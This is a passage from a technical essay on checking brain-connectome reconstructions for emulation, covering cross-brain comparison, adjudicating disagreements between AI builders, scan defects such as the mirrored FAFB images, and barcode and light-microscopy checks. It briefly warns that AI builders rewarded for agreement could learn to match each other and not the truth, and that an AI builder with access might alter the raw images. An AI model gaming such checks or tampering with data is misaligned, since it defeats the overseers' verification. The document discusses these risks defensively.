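Maps of other flies can help find possible errors in a reconstruction of a single fly's brain. If the reconstruction lacks a connection that has more than ten synapses in every other mapped fly, someone should check the images. Comparison with other flies can also reveal errors shared by every reconstruction of the same scan. Researchers discovered this way that the FAFB images were left–right reversed.

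In a comparison between brains, a real peculiarity of one animal looks just like a mapping error. On the right side of FlyWire, the neuron DNp42 receives 34 synapses from the cell type PLP146, but it receives none on the left side or in the hemibrain. Schlegel and colleagues think this difference is probably real and arose by accident during development. A builder that left the connection out would match the other maps better but represent this fly less accurately. Rewarding builders for agreement with other brains would train them to replace an individual's features with average ones.

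Human proofreaders already use one neuron as a guide to another, to a small extent. Where damage had cut off a large branch, FlyWire's team sometimes found the missing piece by looking at the matching neuron on the other side of the brain. The male map's proofreaders compared neurons of the same type side by side to spot inconsistencies. Both practices catch errors, but they give unusual neurons more scrutiny than typical ones, so a mistake that makes a neuron look normal is more likely to be missed. These comparisons also account for some of the agreement between maps.

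A map of another brain is least useful for finding mistakes in the wiring that varies most between individuals. About 84 per cent of the connections in the fly comparison have ten synapses or fewer, and the absence of such a connection from another fly is only weak evidence of a mistake. Researchers have found that some of the wiring in the mushroom body is nearly random, so another fly can't show which inputs a particular Kenyon cell should have. Discarding weak connections makes maps easier to compare, but an emulation of one individual may need them.

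A human brain would be even harder to check against others. Most fly neurons have a recognisable counterpart in other flies, and 59 per cent of the cell types that Schlegel and colleagues matched have only one neuron on each side of the brain. They say it is less clear that vertebrate brains are this regular. Checkers could use other people's brains to test whether a reconstruction has plausible numbers of cells and synapses in each region, but a good imitation would pass that test. To check whether a particular axon in this person's cortex reaches a particular cell, they would have only the one scan and the reconstructions that separate builders made from it.

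## How disagreements between two reconstructions are settled

When two reconstructions are made from the same scan, software can list every place where they differ, and checkers can go back to the images at those places instead of judging the whole brain at once. This list is the main benefit of a second reconstruction, but it is only useful if someone can tell which reconstruction is right, a task called *adjudication*.

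Neuroscientists have been settling disagreements between reconstructions of neurons in retinas, fish and flies for well over a decade. Nearly all of their experience comes from comparing work done by people rather than by AI builders.

### From two maps to a list of questions

Suppose builder A follows an axon across a damaged section and attaches it to a branch with 60 synapses, while builder B attaches the same branch to a neighbouring axon.

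To find this conflict, software first has to align the two maps, because the builders may have stretched and shifted the same images differently. It then pairs each neuron in one map with the neuron that overlaps it most in the other. It has to allow for small offsets. For example, RESCOP, a program for combining several people's tracings of one neuron, treats two tracings as the same fibre if they run within about 0.6 micrometres of each other. A tighter limit would produce false conflicts, and a looser one could miss a tracing that jumps to a neighbouring fibre.

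A simple comparison of the wiring would now report 60 conflicts, one for each synapse on the branch. It is better to trace them back to the point where the maps diverge, so the checker has one question to answer instead of 60.

The next step is to rank the questions, because some errors do far more damage than others. In a mammal, missing one branch point can leave out thousands of a neuron's synapses, while missing a spine (a tiny outgrowth that receives signals) leaves out a few at most. Schneider-Mizell, Gerhard and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila*, found 91 missed or incomplete branches in six neurons of a fly larva. All but two were on small twigs, and more than 40 made no difference to the wiring. They could tolerate such losses because they mainly wanted to find strong connections that recur from fly to fly, but the same losses might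 not be tolerable in an emulation of one individual.

The checker then examines the images, preferably without knowing which builder gave which answer, and should record a verdict of A, B, neither or undecided, with a reason. *SynAnno*, by Lauenburg, Troidl and colleagues, describes software that works this way for synapses. Users mark each synapse as correct, incorrect or unsure, then return to the doubtful ones and give each a specific error label. Such records can reveal that many conflicts share a cause. If thousands come from one badly aligned stretch of images, it makes more sense to realign the images and run both builders again than to settle the conflicts one by one.

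### Combining many people's tracings

RESCOP's developers began in 2011 by comparing two experts' tracings of the same neuron in a rabbit's retina. The tracings differed at 12 places along 0.8 millimetres of fibre. Ten were branches that one expert had overlooked, and the experts quickly agreed on these when they looked again. Only one place, where two fibres touched tip to tip, needed close inspection.

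The developers then had 50 people trace a neuron with about 0.6 millimetres of fibre. In groups of 25, everyone agreed at 68 per cent of locations, and all but one person agreed at another 8 per cent. Only one person traced a further 10 per cent, probably by mistake. Two people seldom lose concentration at the same spot, so the images were probably hard to read at most of the remaining 14 per cent.

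RESCOP uses these votes to estimate how likely an annotator is to trace each short stretch of fibre, and keeps the stretch if the chance is probably above one half. Unlike a majority vote, it often keeps a stretch that fewer than half of the annotators traced, probably because annotators overlook real branches more often than they invent false ones.

One person's tracing differed from the combined tracing of all 50 at 15.5 places on average. Combining five people's tracings reduced this to 7.2, ten to 2.1, and 25 to 1.0, or about one error per 600 micrometres. These figures somewhat understate the errors, because the smaller groups came from the same 50 people, and any mistake that most of the 50 made counted as correct.

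Retracing only the doubtful parts of a cell takes much less work than retracing all of it. For one type of neuron in the mouse retina, the developers expected about ten errors per cell after two tracings. They calculated that reducing this to one error would take 18 or 19 tracings of the whole cell, but an average of only four if people kept re-examining only the difficult places.

In *3-dimensional electron microscopic imaging of the zebrafish olfactory bulb* (2016), Wanner, Genoud and Friedrich traced 1,022 neurons, about 98 per cent of those in a larval zebrafish's olfactory bulb. Three people traced each neuron, and software marked the points where their tracings diverged. An expert inspected each point and usually asked two more people to trace the fibre around it. The team repeated this until no mismatches remained. Missing and wrong branches then typically made up less than 5 per cent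 of a neuron's length.

More tracers do not always give a better result. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues compared a RESCOP consensus of four people with a single reconstruction that their team had reviewed and corrected. An expert settled every disagreement, producing an answer key of 1,341 receiving sites. Both methods found 1,001 of these, the consensus alone found 111, and the single reconstruction alone found 229. The consensus missed about twice as many sites as the single reconstruction and took 108 hours instead of 26. Both methods still found the same connections between the six neurons.

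The answer key could not include sites that both methods missed. The capture-recapture formula suggests a rough minimum of 25 of these (229 × 111 / 1,001).

### Votes and experts in EyeWire

The online game EyeWire recruited more than 100,000 players to help map a mouse retina. In *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014) explain that software had already cut the scan into small fragments. Each player received a small cube of the scan with part of one neuron coloured, and picked the other fragments that belonged to that neuron. Several players worked on each cube, and the program took a vote on every fragment. The result was much more accurate than any single player's work.

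Voting failed on starburst cells, whose branches are so thin that they can appear to stop. According to EyeWire's *Weighted Votes*, the average player could not follow such a branch across a cube, so the reconstructed branches stopped growing. The project then gave a full vote only to players who had been more than 80 per cent accurate on these cells, and a tenth of a vote to everyone else. With this change, it needed three to seven players per cube instead of 11 to 18.

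Experts still had to correct 8 per cent of the starburst cubes, using a special account called GrimReaper that let them overrule the vote. The account also showed them how a cube fitted into the whole neuron, so they had more information than the players as well as more skill.

EyeWire had no answer key, so it gave high scores to players who agreed with other players. That worked reasonably well for people, but it would be a bad way to train builders. Each builder would learn to predict the others' answers, which would remove the conflicts but not the errors.

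Large fly projects now rely mainly on trained staff who correct a single automatic segmentation. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 experts proofread the male fly over three years. In *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, the proofreaders worked on similar tasks at the same time so that they could discuss difficult decisions. Discussion probably improves the decisions, but the proofreaders' opinions are no longer independent once they have discussed a case.

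### Choosing a judge

A majority vote is a poor way to settle hard places, for the reasons given in the section on probability. A third builder acting as judge can also be a poor judge despite high overall accuracy. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of places are hard, each builder is right at 99.4 per cent of places. But about 72 per cent of the conflicts between two builders occur at hard places, where a third builder is as likely to be wrong as right, so it would settle only about 64 per cent of all conflicts correctly. If it had learned from the same labels as builder A, it would also tend to side with A.

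Trained proofreading models may have the same weakness, even those that match people on ordinary decisions. Developers should test any automatic judge on past conflicts with known answers.

Human experts can use context that a builder may have ignored, such as the normal shape of a cell type. But they make careless mistakes, and they may wrongly overrule a builder that interprets tissue better than they do. A useful check is to give the same conflicts to two experts separately. If they often disagree, a single expert's verdict should not settle a conflict.

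New physical evidence is the best way to settle a disagreement when it is available, because it does not depend on anyone's reading of the original images. For example, E11 Bio (2024) describes protein barcodes that can help show which pieces belong to the same neuron. However, the barcodes have to be in the tissue before it is imaged, so nobody can add them to resolve a conflict over a finished electron microscope scan.

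### When the images do not contain the answer

Sometimes no judge can settle a conflict from the scan. RESCOP's developers point out that if people are equally likely to continue tracing a fibre or stop, more votes will never settle it. When they halved the resolution of one set of images, tracing became substantially less reliable.

In such cases, the right verdict is "undecided", with a probability for each possible answer. Existing tools can store some of this information. CATMAID, the software that Schneider-Mizell and colleagues used, lets a tracer lower the confidence value at a doubtful point. Kim and colleagues had their staff note ambiguous places for later examination. Someone may eventually pick an answer to complete the map, leaving the people who use it unable to tell that the answer was a guess.

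The builder could instead keep the alternatives. If two axons enter a damaged patch and two leave it, there are two ways to pair them, and the builder could make a version of the emulation with each. Twenty such patches would give about a million combinations, so for a whole brain the builder would have to sample perhaps a hundred versions, choosing each pairing at random according to its probability. If some behaviour differs greatly between versions, the recipients would know that the scan does not determine it. They could also find which unresolved patches caused the difference and look for more evidence there.

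The choices must be consistent within each version, so if the first axon takes one exit, the second has to take the other. Choosing separately for each axon would sometimes connect both to the same fibre, which neither builder proposed.

### How many conflicts a mouse brain would produce

A mouse brain has at least 100 billion synapses. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* puts the neocortex alone at 88.7 billion. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* puts the whole brain at about 500 times the size of the mapped cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Multiplying the 523 million synapses detected there by 500 gives about 260 billion. This may be an overestimate, because synapses are packed more densely in the cortex than in regions such as the cerebellum and brainstem (Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues, 2020, *Estimation of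 the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*).

The table uses the round figure of 100 billion and assumes that a person settles each conflict in 30 seconds and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Synapses on which the two maps agree | Conflicts | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 10 million | 42 |
| 99.9% | 100 million | 417 |
| 99% | 1 billion | 4,170 |
| 75% | 25 billion | 104,000 |

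At 99.9 per cent agreement, the work would take about 830,000 hours, which is a large but feasible project. By comparison, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that manually proofreading a mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years with today's technology. But 99.9 per cent is very close agreement. The two methods that Schneider-Mizell and colleagues compared agreed on only 75 per cent of receiving sites, though people did the tracing and the neurons were a fly's.

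Grouping the conflicts would save a lot of time. Suppose that 90 million of the 100 million conflicts come from wrongly attached branches with 50 synapses each. Checkers would then examine 1.8 million branches and 10 million single synapses. Even if each branch took ten minutes, the total would be about 190 working years instead of 417. An automatic judge could settle most of the rest, with people checking a random sample of its decisions.

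### Checking the places where builders agree

The list of conflicts doesn't include places where both builders made the same mistake. When two people on Kim and colleagues' staff reconstructed the same block of tissue, a third sometimes settled their disagreements and occasionally found errors that both had made. If two maps agree on 99.9 billion synapses but are both wrong about one in a thousand of them, they share about 100 million hidden errors, as many as the number of conflicts.

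Checkers therefore also need to examine a random sample of the places where the two reconstructions agree. The sample size they need is almost independent of the size of the brain. As with the software trials described earlier, they can be 99 per cent confident that the error rate is below p if they check about 4.6/p places and find no errors. The table uses 95 per cent confidence, which requires about 3/p places.

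| Places checked, with no errors found | Error rate is below | Hidden errors in a mouse brain, at most | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | 25 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 250 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 2,500 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 25,000 |

A single error in the sample of 3,000 would raise the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per thousand. The sample should also be spread over many neurons, because 3,000 synapses from only 30 branches would give little more information than 30 separate observations.

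Extra checks at hard places would find shared errors faster. In the example where 1 per cent of places are hard, a random sample of 3,000 agreed places would include about 15 hard ones, and both builders would be wrong at seven or eight of these. If checkers could recognise hard places in advance, for instance by damage or thin fibres, checking 100 agreed hard places would reveal about 50 errors. They would still need the random sample, because some hard places may look easy.

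*Large-volume en-bloc staining for electron microscopy-based connectomics* shows how to measure tracing difficulty from a random sample. Seven people traced fibres from 116 random starting points in a new scan, and RESCOP predicted from their votes how accurate any number of tracers would be. Several builders could do the same at random points in a brain.

All of these limits assume that the checkers recognise an error when they see one. If they miss half of the errors, the true limit is twice as high. If they wrongly reject one correct synapse in a thousand, a sample of 300,000 will produce about 300 false alarms, and someone will have to re-examine each one. Where a defect in the scan makes the wrong answer look right, the checkers will probably accept it, as both builders did.

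## Errors in the scan itself and the limits of rescanning

Adding builders or checkers does nothing about errors in the scan they all share. Finding those errors takes evidence from outside the scan.

### A fly brain in mirror image

The clearest example is FAFB, the scan behind both FlyWire and Google's segmentation. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues cut the fly's brain into 7,062 sections about 40 nanometres thick (*A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, 2018). Left and right somehow changed places during imaging. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first public report of the mistake, about five years after the images came out.

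Comparing reconstructions could not have revealed the reversal. Google's segmentation and FlyWire's could have matched at every voxel while both were mirrored. A builder would have found no contradiction in either one, because a mirror image of a brain has the same neurons, connections and synapse counts as the original.

The asymmetric body, a small structure in the fly brain, is usually about four times larger on the right than on the left. Once the FlyWire map was complete and its cell types were labeled, the larger one was on the apparent left. This suggested that the scan was mirrored, but the fly could also have been one of the rare individuals whose asymmetry is reversed. Researchers could not tell which from what they knew about other flies.

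Because the sections themselves still existed, Schlegel and colleagues could check the electron microscope images against them. They picked out some sections with conspicuous staining and preparation flaws and looked at them under a light microscope. The flaws confirmed that the images were reversed.

By then the alignment, the segmentation and years of proofreading all used the reversed coordinates, and the team judged it impractical to correct the raw data. They instead corrected the labels, so that a neuron labelled "left" was on the fly's left, and released software that flips the data for comparison with other brains. The correction reversed the side reported in some earlier findings. For example, a set of touch-sensitive neurons that researchers had reported on the right side of the head is now labelled as being on the left.

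Researchers could discover the error only because it affected a feature that hardly varies between flies and because the tissue had survived. Many possible errors, such as a few hidden inputs to one Kenyon cell, would affect features that vary more.

A complete reversal might be easier to notice in a person. If engineers connected a mirrored human brain to an ordinary simulated body, the emulated person would probably see familiar text backwards. Small errors in the scan would produce no such obvious symptom.

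### Gaps, folds and bad stains

Most scan defects are less severe. Zheng and colleagues could not use about 3 per cent of FAFB's camera images, which were lost during preparation or imaging. Folds and dark deposits spoiled the brightness of another 0.5 per cent. In one place, three consecutive sections are missing, leaving a gap of about 120 nanometres, more than twice the width of the thinnest axons. A fibre that crosses such a gap at a slant can emerge closer to where a neighbouring fibre entered than to where it entered itself.

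The harm a gap does depends on what crosses it. *Comparative Connectomics Reveals How Partner Identity, Location, and Activity Specify Synaptic Connectivity* (2021) used a scan of part of a fly larva's nervous system with a gap in the sections. The researchers could not fully reconstruct three types of neuron, called Griddle, Drunken and Ladder, but they could reconstruct all the dendrites of another type, called Basin. The percentage of missing images is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular circuit is intact.

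Staining can also fail in individual cells. One of FAFB's dark neurons is a smell neuron whose axon is dark on the left side of the brain and normal on the right. Schlegel and colleagues usually left dark neurons out of their analyses of connections. Builders copying an individual brain can't leave neurons out, and their synapse detectors may all miss the same synapses.

When damage is visible in a scan, people know to be careful, and builders may fill a gap with different guesses, which gives checkers a conflict to investigate. Damage that happened before preservation may leave no such signs. If some synapses separate after the blood supply stops but before the fixative arrives, a perfect scan will show them as absent, and every builder will correctly report what the scan shows.

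Fly researchers can avoid much of this by choosing a good specimen. According to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the male-fly team dissected hundreds of flies, examined the 44 most promising nervous systems with X-rays, and scanned the best one. Even so, a few cells at the edge of the volume were too damaged to reconstruct.

### When software alters the images

Software often processes the images before any builder sees them. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, the paper on the hemibrain, describes two such steps. One program removed streaks that the microscope had left. The researchers had also trained their segmentation network on only two of the 13 slabs of tissue, and it did badly on the others, so they used a second network to make the other slabs' images look more like the training slabs. They constrained this second network to preserve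 fine structure, and segmentation improved. But if it had blurred a membrane, anyone who received only the altered images could not have known.

A newer X-ray method fills in detail that the scanner never measured. In *Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging via Data-Consistent Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging*, Fang, Levitan and colleagues (2026) imaged slabs of mouse brain about 5 micrometres thick. X-rays cannot usefully pass through a wide slab edge-on, so the scanner tilts the slab and rotates it. This leaves some three-dimensional information missing from every view, so fine structures look smeared from top to bottom.

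The researchers trained a generative model on nine X-ray volumes of mouse brain that did not have this problem. Their software starts from random noise, then alternates between using the model to make the volume look more like brain tissue and adjusting the volume to fit the measured views. In a simulated test on a tenth volume, the result's match to the true image in the unmeasured part scored 0.87, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for a conventional method.

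This is an improvement, but fitting the measured views cannot correct detail that those views don't contain. If the model adds a plausible but false membrane where the views lack information, two builders could trace it in the same way and agree. Fang and colleagues ran the reconstruction 20 times and mapped where the results varied, which was mostly where information was missing. Builders should receive that map, but all 20 runs used the same trained model, so a mistake the model always makes would not show up as variation. It would be safer to give each builder the original measurements and let it form its own images.

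### What is left to scan again

Scanning methods differ in how much tissue they leave for a second look.

| Method | Example | What remains afterwards | What people can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin sections kept on grids or tape | FAFB | The sections | Anything visible in a surviving section |
| Milling | Hemibrain, male fly | None of the imaged tissue | Only other pictures taken before milling |
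| X-ray imaging | Small pieces of mouse brain | The whole piece | The same tissue, with X-rays or an electron microscope |

FAFB's sections sit on metal grids with etched marks, barcodes and serial numbers, so people can find a particular section again. Zheng and colleagues reimaged part of one section at 0.5 nanometres per pixel, eight times finer than the original scan. However, rescanning can't recover a lost section.

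Milling destroys the tissue, so it cannot be rescanned and the images are the only record of it. The male-fly team cut the nervous system into 66 slabs, most of them 20 micrometres thick. Over about a year, seven machines imaged the slabs by repeatedly photographing the surface and shaving it away with an ion beam. Each pass removed about 8 nanometres, which UKRI describes as roughly one ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair. A 20-micrometre slab takes about 2,500 passes.

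There are good reasons to accept this. Milling gives equally fine detail in all three directions and avoids many of the defects of thin sections, and the hemibrain's makers say this made automatic segmentation and proofreading easier. Each cut between slabs lost only about 30 nanometres of tissue. So milling probably reduces the errors builders make, but it makes errors in the scan harder to find. If the male fly's images had been mirrored, nobody could have checked the tissue afterwards. The team might still have found the mistake, because they had inspected the slabs with a light microscope and X-rays before milling them.

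### X-ray imaging as a first pass

X-rays can image a block of tissue without cutting it, but until recently the dose needed for fine detail destroyed the sample. Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues avoided this in *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* (2025) by cooling mouse brain tissue to below 95 kelvin and embedding it in a resin developed for the nuclear and aerospace industries. They also used software to correct for the sample deforming during imaging, and reached a resolution of 38 nanometres in a piece of about 10 × 10 × 5 micrometres.

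To test whether people could see synapses in the X-ray images, the researchers imaged the same tissue again with an electron microscope and used those images as the correct answer. Annotators judged whether each of 240 random cubes, one micrometre wide, contained a synapse. Using the X-ray images, they found 65 per cent of the cubes that contained one, and 80 per cent of the cubes they picked did contain one. In a separate test along five dendrites, they recognised 225 of 338 synapses. Both tests used images taken at a lower dose than the 38-nanometre ones. Results tended to be better at a higher dose, but the test of this used only 29 cubes.

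Electron microscopy still worked after the X-ray scan. Membranes, mitochondria and the vesicles that hold neurotransmitter were intact, though one sample showed mild streaking. But the researchers milled the tissue for this follow-up, and they say that cutting the tough resin into very thin sections may need more work. It remains to be shown that tissue given a high-dose X-ray scan can then be cut into thin sections that people can keep.

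X-ray images are not yet good enough to replace electron microscopy. Software made split and merge errors on the thinner fibres, and Bosch, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging spotlight*, say that resolving every cell membrane will require a resolution below 20 nanometres. The dose needed rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution, so going from 38 to 20 nanometres would take about 13 times as much, or roughly 33 billion grays (the unit of absorbed radiation). The tissue has so far survived about 11.5 billion. Even so, the researchers cite theoretical estimates that the resin is already tough enough, and they expect better software to help.

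Size is the other obstacle, because a cubic millimetre is two million times the volume of the piece imaged at 38 nanometres. Two European synchrotrons, ALBA and ESRF, have committed to building X-ray instruments dedicated to biological tissue, which should help. Another approach is to swell the tissue before X-raying it, but *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) has so far shown only cell bodies this way.

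A first-pass X-ray image would be enough to reveal a mirrored scan or a misplaced slab, even if it were too coarse to show every synapse. At 38 nanometres, it could also help builders follow the thicker fibres, though probably not the thinnest, across sections that were later lost.

### What to arrange before scanning

Imaging everything twice is the most direct precaution. A milling machine could photograph each surface twice before shaving it away, though this would nearly double the imaging time. With thin sections, re-imaging only a sample would take much less time. Zheng and colleagues' faster microscopes took less than 7 minutes per section, plus about 10 minutes to change grids and set up. Re-imaging every hundredth section of FAFB, or about 70 in all, would take around 20 hours. One section would be enough to expose a fault that affects the whole scan. For faults that affect sections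 at random, 70 clean results would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 4 per cent of sections are affected.

The second pass should use a different instrument and different software, because a microscope with the wrong settings will produce the same errors again. There is some precedent for this. *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* (2025) reports similar contrast and resolution from two X-ray methods used on the same piece of brain at two synchrotrons. But both methods relied on the same metal stain, so a badly stained cell could have caused errors in both scans.

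Putting some writing next to the tissue is an easy way to detect mirroring. If the same camera and software process both, and the writing comes out backwards, the image of the brain is mirrored too.

Projects that use milling can't keep a piece of tissue permanently without leaving a hole in the map, but they can delay destroying it. They could scan and reconstruct a few slabs, check the results against the X-ray images, and only then mill the rest. A fault in the settings would spoil those slabs instead of the whole brain.

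The raw data also need protection, especially if an AI builder could gain access to them. As each image leaves the microscope, a computer can calculate a fingerprint, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one pixel. Several organisations independent of the builder should hold copies of the fingerprints, and at least two should hold the images. FAFB takes up a manageable 106 terabytes or so, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that even a small mammal's brain could produce an exabyte, more than 9,000 times as much. Few organisations could afford to store that, but many could store the fingerprints, since those for FAFB's 21 million images, at 32 bytes each, would take up less than 700 megabytes.

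Fingerprints show that nobody has changed the images since the scan, but not that the images were correct to begin with. FAFB's images were mirrored, and a fingerprint check would not have caught the error. The custodians should therefore also keep the microscope settings, the original measurements and a record of every processing step, so that someone who finds a fault can correct it at the source and run the builders again. Schlegel and colleagues found this impractical partly because so much human work depended on the old coordinates. It might be much easier if AI systems did most of that work.

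A person has only one brain, so technicians cannot prepare hundreds of specimens and choose the best, or start again with another if the scan goes wrong. They can rehearse the whole procedure on animals and donated tissue. Medical images taken during the person's life could confirm which side of the scan is left and whether any large structure is missing, but they are far too coarse to show single synapses.

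## Checking a reconstruction with other imaging and molecular methods

A measurement whose errors have a different physical cause is less likely to repeat a reconstruction's mistakes than a second reading of the same images, which tends to go wrong in the same places. For example, if the membrane between two axons looks blurred under an electron microscope, two builders may both mistake the axons for one. A fluorescent protein that fills only one of the axons will still distinguish them.

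Such a measurement can help even if it is much less accurate than a builder. In the earlier example with 1 per cent hard places, one builder errs at 0.60 per cent of places and two err together at 0.25 per cent. Suppose checkers replace the second builder with a measurement that is wrong at 10 per cent of places and is no more likely to fail where builders do. Only 0.06 per cent of places would then hold an undetected error. But the measurement would also raise many false alarms, contradicting a correct builder at about 99,000 places per million, while two builders disagree at fewer than 7,000. Such a crude check is therefore better for settling conflicts and testing samples than for checking a whole brain.

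Even a different kind of measurement can share some causes of error, such as damage that happened before the tissue was fixed.

### Light microscopy of known neurons

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer together than 200 to 300 nanometres, or about 1,000 nanometres in depth (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025, *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*). That is far too coarse for tracing neurons in tissue where every cell is stained, but fine enough when only a few cells glow. Fly researchers breed flies in which chosen cell types make a fluorescent protein, photograph those cells, and use software to search for the reconstructed neuron with the most similar shape.

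The same comparison can expose errors in a FlyWire neuron. If the neuron has a large branch in a region that its type never enters in the light-microscope pictures, it may contain a merge error. If it lacks a branch that the type always has, that branch may have been split off by mistake. The pictures show little of the thin twigs, and because they come from other flies, they cannot confirm features unique to the FlyWire fly.

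For *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers linked 3,025 hand-traced neurons in the FAFB scan and 5,902 neurons in the hemibrain to cell types with a known transmitter, many by matching shapes. They did this to identify the cells, and a score for overall shape does not measure how many synapses are assigned to the wrong neuron. They also found a fault in one light-microscope collection of 23,513 neuron shapes, which did not fit the expected patterns for the three most common transmitters, so they made little use of it.

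### Protein barcodes

A barcode gives each neuron a label that can be read anywhere along its length. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, describe a system called PRISM. They injected a mouse's hippocampus with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein with one of 18 small tags. Each infected neuron took up a random handful of the viruses and filled with their tagged proteins, so the presence or absence of each tag is one bit of the neuron's barcode. At least three weeks later, the researchers removed the brain, swelled slices of it to five times their original width, and stained for a few tags at a time, washing out the stain between rounds.

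Two pieces of the same neuron should carry the same code. If one half of a reconstructed cell has tags 2, 5 and 11 and the other half has tags 3 and 5, the software has probably merged two neurons. If a fibre ends at a gap and another with the same code starts on the far side, they are probably parts of the same neuron. Park and colleagues point out that lost sections forced the makers of the cubic-millimetre mouse map to reconstruct the tissue in separate blocks, a problem that barcodes might solve.

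When the researchers gave the barcodes to the segmentation software, the number of corrections needed on their test data fell from 1,466 to 690. Using the barcodes to rejoin fragments in part of the volume improved a standard score for split errors, where 0 is perfect, from 0.144 to 0.057, but worsened the score for merge errors from 0.010 to 0.029. Overall, they report that software could trace about eight times as far without an error. The comparison was with single-colour images of the same swollen tissue, so it does not show how much barcodes would improve on an electron microscope map.

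Most of the team works for E11 Bio, the non-profit developing PRISM. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, its founder, Payne (2024), sought partners and predicted large savings from the method, so outside tests would be valuable. The abstract of *Combinatorial protein barcodes* claims that software can reconnect fibres across hundreds of micrometres, but one reader who commented publicly on the paper could find no measured case of this. The evidence for the larger gaps came from simulating them.

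### How many merges a barcode would miss

Suppose a code has k bits, each present in half of all neurons, independently of the others. Two random neurons match on any one bit half the time, so they match on all k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If a segmentation contains 10,000 false merges, each joining two random neurons, an average of 10,000 × 2⁻ᵏ would show no conflict.

| Usable bits | Chance that two neurons share a code | Merges missed, out of 10,000 |
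|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 625 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 20 |
| 18 | 1 in 262,144 | Probably none |

In the PRISM pilot, 26 of the 146 labelled cell bodies shared their combination of tags with at least one other, although Balwit writes in *Barcoding Brains* that no two cells end up with the same combination. Of the 10,585 possible pairs, 20 matched, or about 1 in 530, so the 18 tags distinguished cells only about as well as nine ideal bits would. On average, each tag appeared in only 22 per cent of the labelled cells, and most of the shared codes consisted of a single tag.

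Unlabelled neurons are a bigger problem. Of the 298 cell bodies in the volume, 152 had no tags. If merges join labelled and unlabelled neurons at random, about 26 per cent will join two unlabelled ones. About 2,600 of the 10,000 merges would therefore go undetected, however many bits the code had.

The calculation also assumes that checkers read every bit correctly. If they misread 1 per cent of bits, two readings of one neuron's nine-bit code will differ about one time in six, producing many false conflicts. They could ignore single-bit differences, but then two random neurons would pass as the same neuron about 1 time in 51, and about 200 of the 10,000 merges would escape instead of 20. However, Park and colleagues also use how brightly each tag glows, which adds information that a count of bits leaves out. Neighbouring neurons, though, may have more similar codes than random ones do if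 they received similar doses of virus.

Repairing a split takes more bits than detecting a merge, because the right fibre must be picked from many candidates. If 50 fibres come out of a gap and one is the right continuation, nine bits leave a 9 per cent chance that at least one wrong fibre has the same code as the right one. With 500 fibres, the chance is 62 per cent. This is why Park and colleagues matched fragments mainly within small neighbourhoods.

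If every builder in the redundancy proposal uses the barcodes, a misleading code can lead them all into the same error, and the checkers have no separate evidence. A project could instead give the builders 12 tags and keep six for the checkers. The builders might lose little accuracy, since the reader who commented on the preprint noticed that it improved only slightly between 12 and 18 tags. Six tags of the pilot's quality would be worth about three ideal bits, so checkers using them would miss one merge in eight between labelled neurons. That miss rate is too high for finding every error but low enough for estimating how many there are.

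### Connectomics with a light microscope

LICONN enlarges tissue about sixteenfold and stains all its proteins, so every cell is visible. The enlargement gives an ordinary light microscope an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in six and a half hours.

To test whether people could trace axons in these images, they used mice bred to make a green fluorescent protein in a few neurons. Two tracers who could not see the green signal followed 37 stretches of axon, 0.88 millimetres in all, and settled their disagreements. The green signal showed one error in the paths the tracers had agreed on. With only one error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 6 errors per millimetre. In a similar test on dendrites, tracers found 259 of 289 spines.

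The green signal was not fully independent of the ordinary images. They came from the same swollen gel, so a tear or distortion in it could have affected both. The researchers also used the two together when they drew the correct paths.

The comparison with electron microscopy was much weaker. Spine density, the sizes of spine heads, and the balance of excitatory and inhibitory inputs (90 per cent to 10) were similar to those in earlier electron microscope studies. But those studies used other animals, and two maps can match on all these averages while showing connections between different cells. A better test would image the same piece of tissue with both LICONN and electron microscopy. That looks difficult, because LICONN heats the tissue to 95 degrees Celsius in detergent before swelling it.

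LICONN also offers a way to train builders without human labels. Tavakoli and colleagues stained two proteins, bassoon on the sending side of synapses and SHANK2 on the receiving side of excitatory ones. They then trained a network to predict the proteins' locations from the ordinary images. The training data included about 13,650 synapses, compared with 1,965 in CREMI. On a test block, the network's F1 score for complete synapses was 0.92. A builder trained this way would be less likely to repeat a labeller's misconceptions, though it could learn errors in the staining. About 2 per cent of the spine heads that the researchers examined had the dense structure of an excitatory synapse but no SHANK2 signal.

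### Transmitters predicted from electron images

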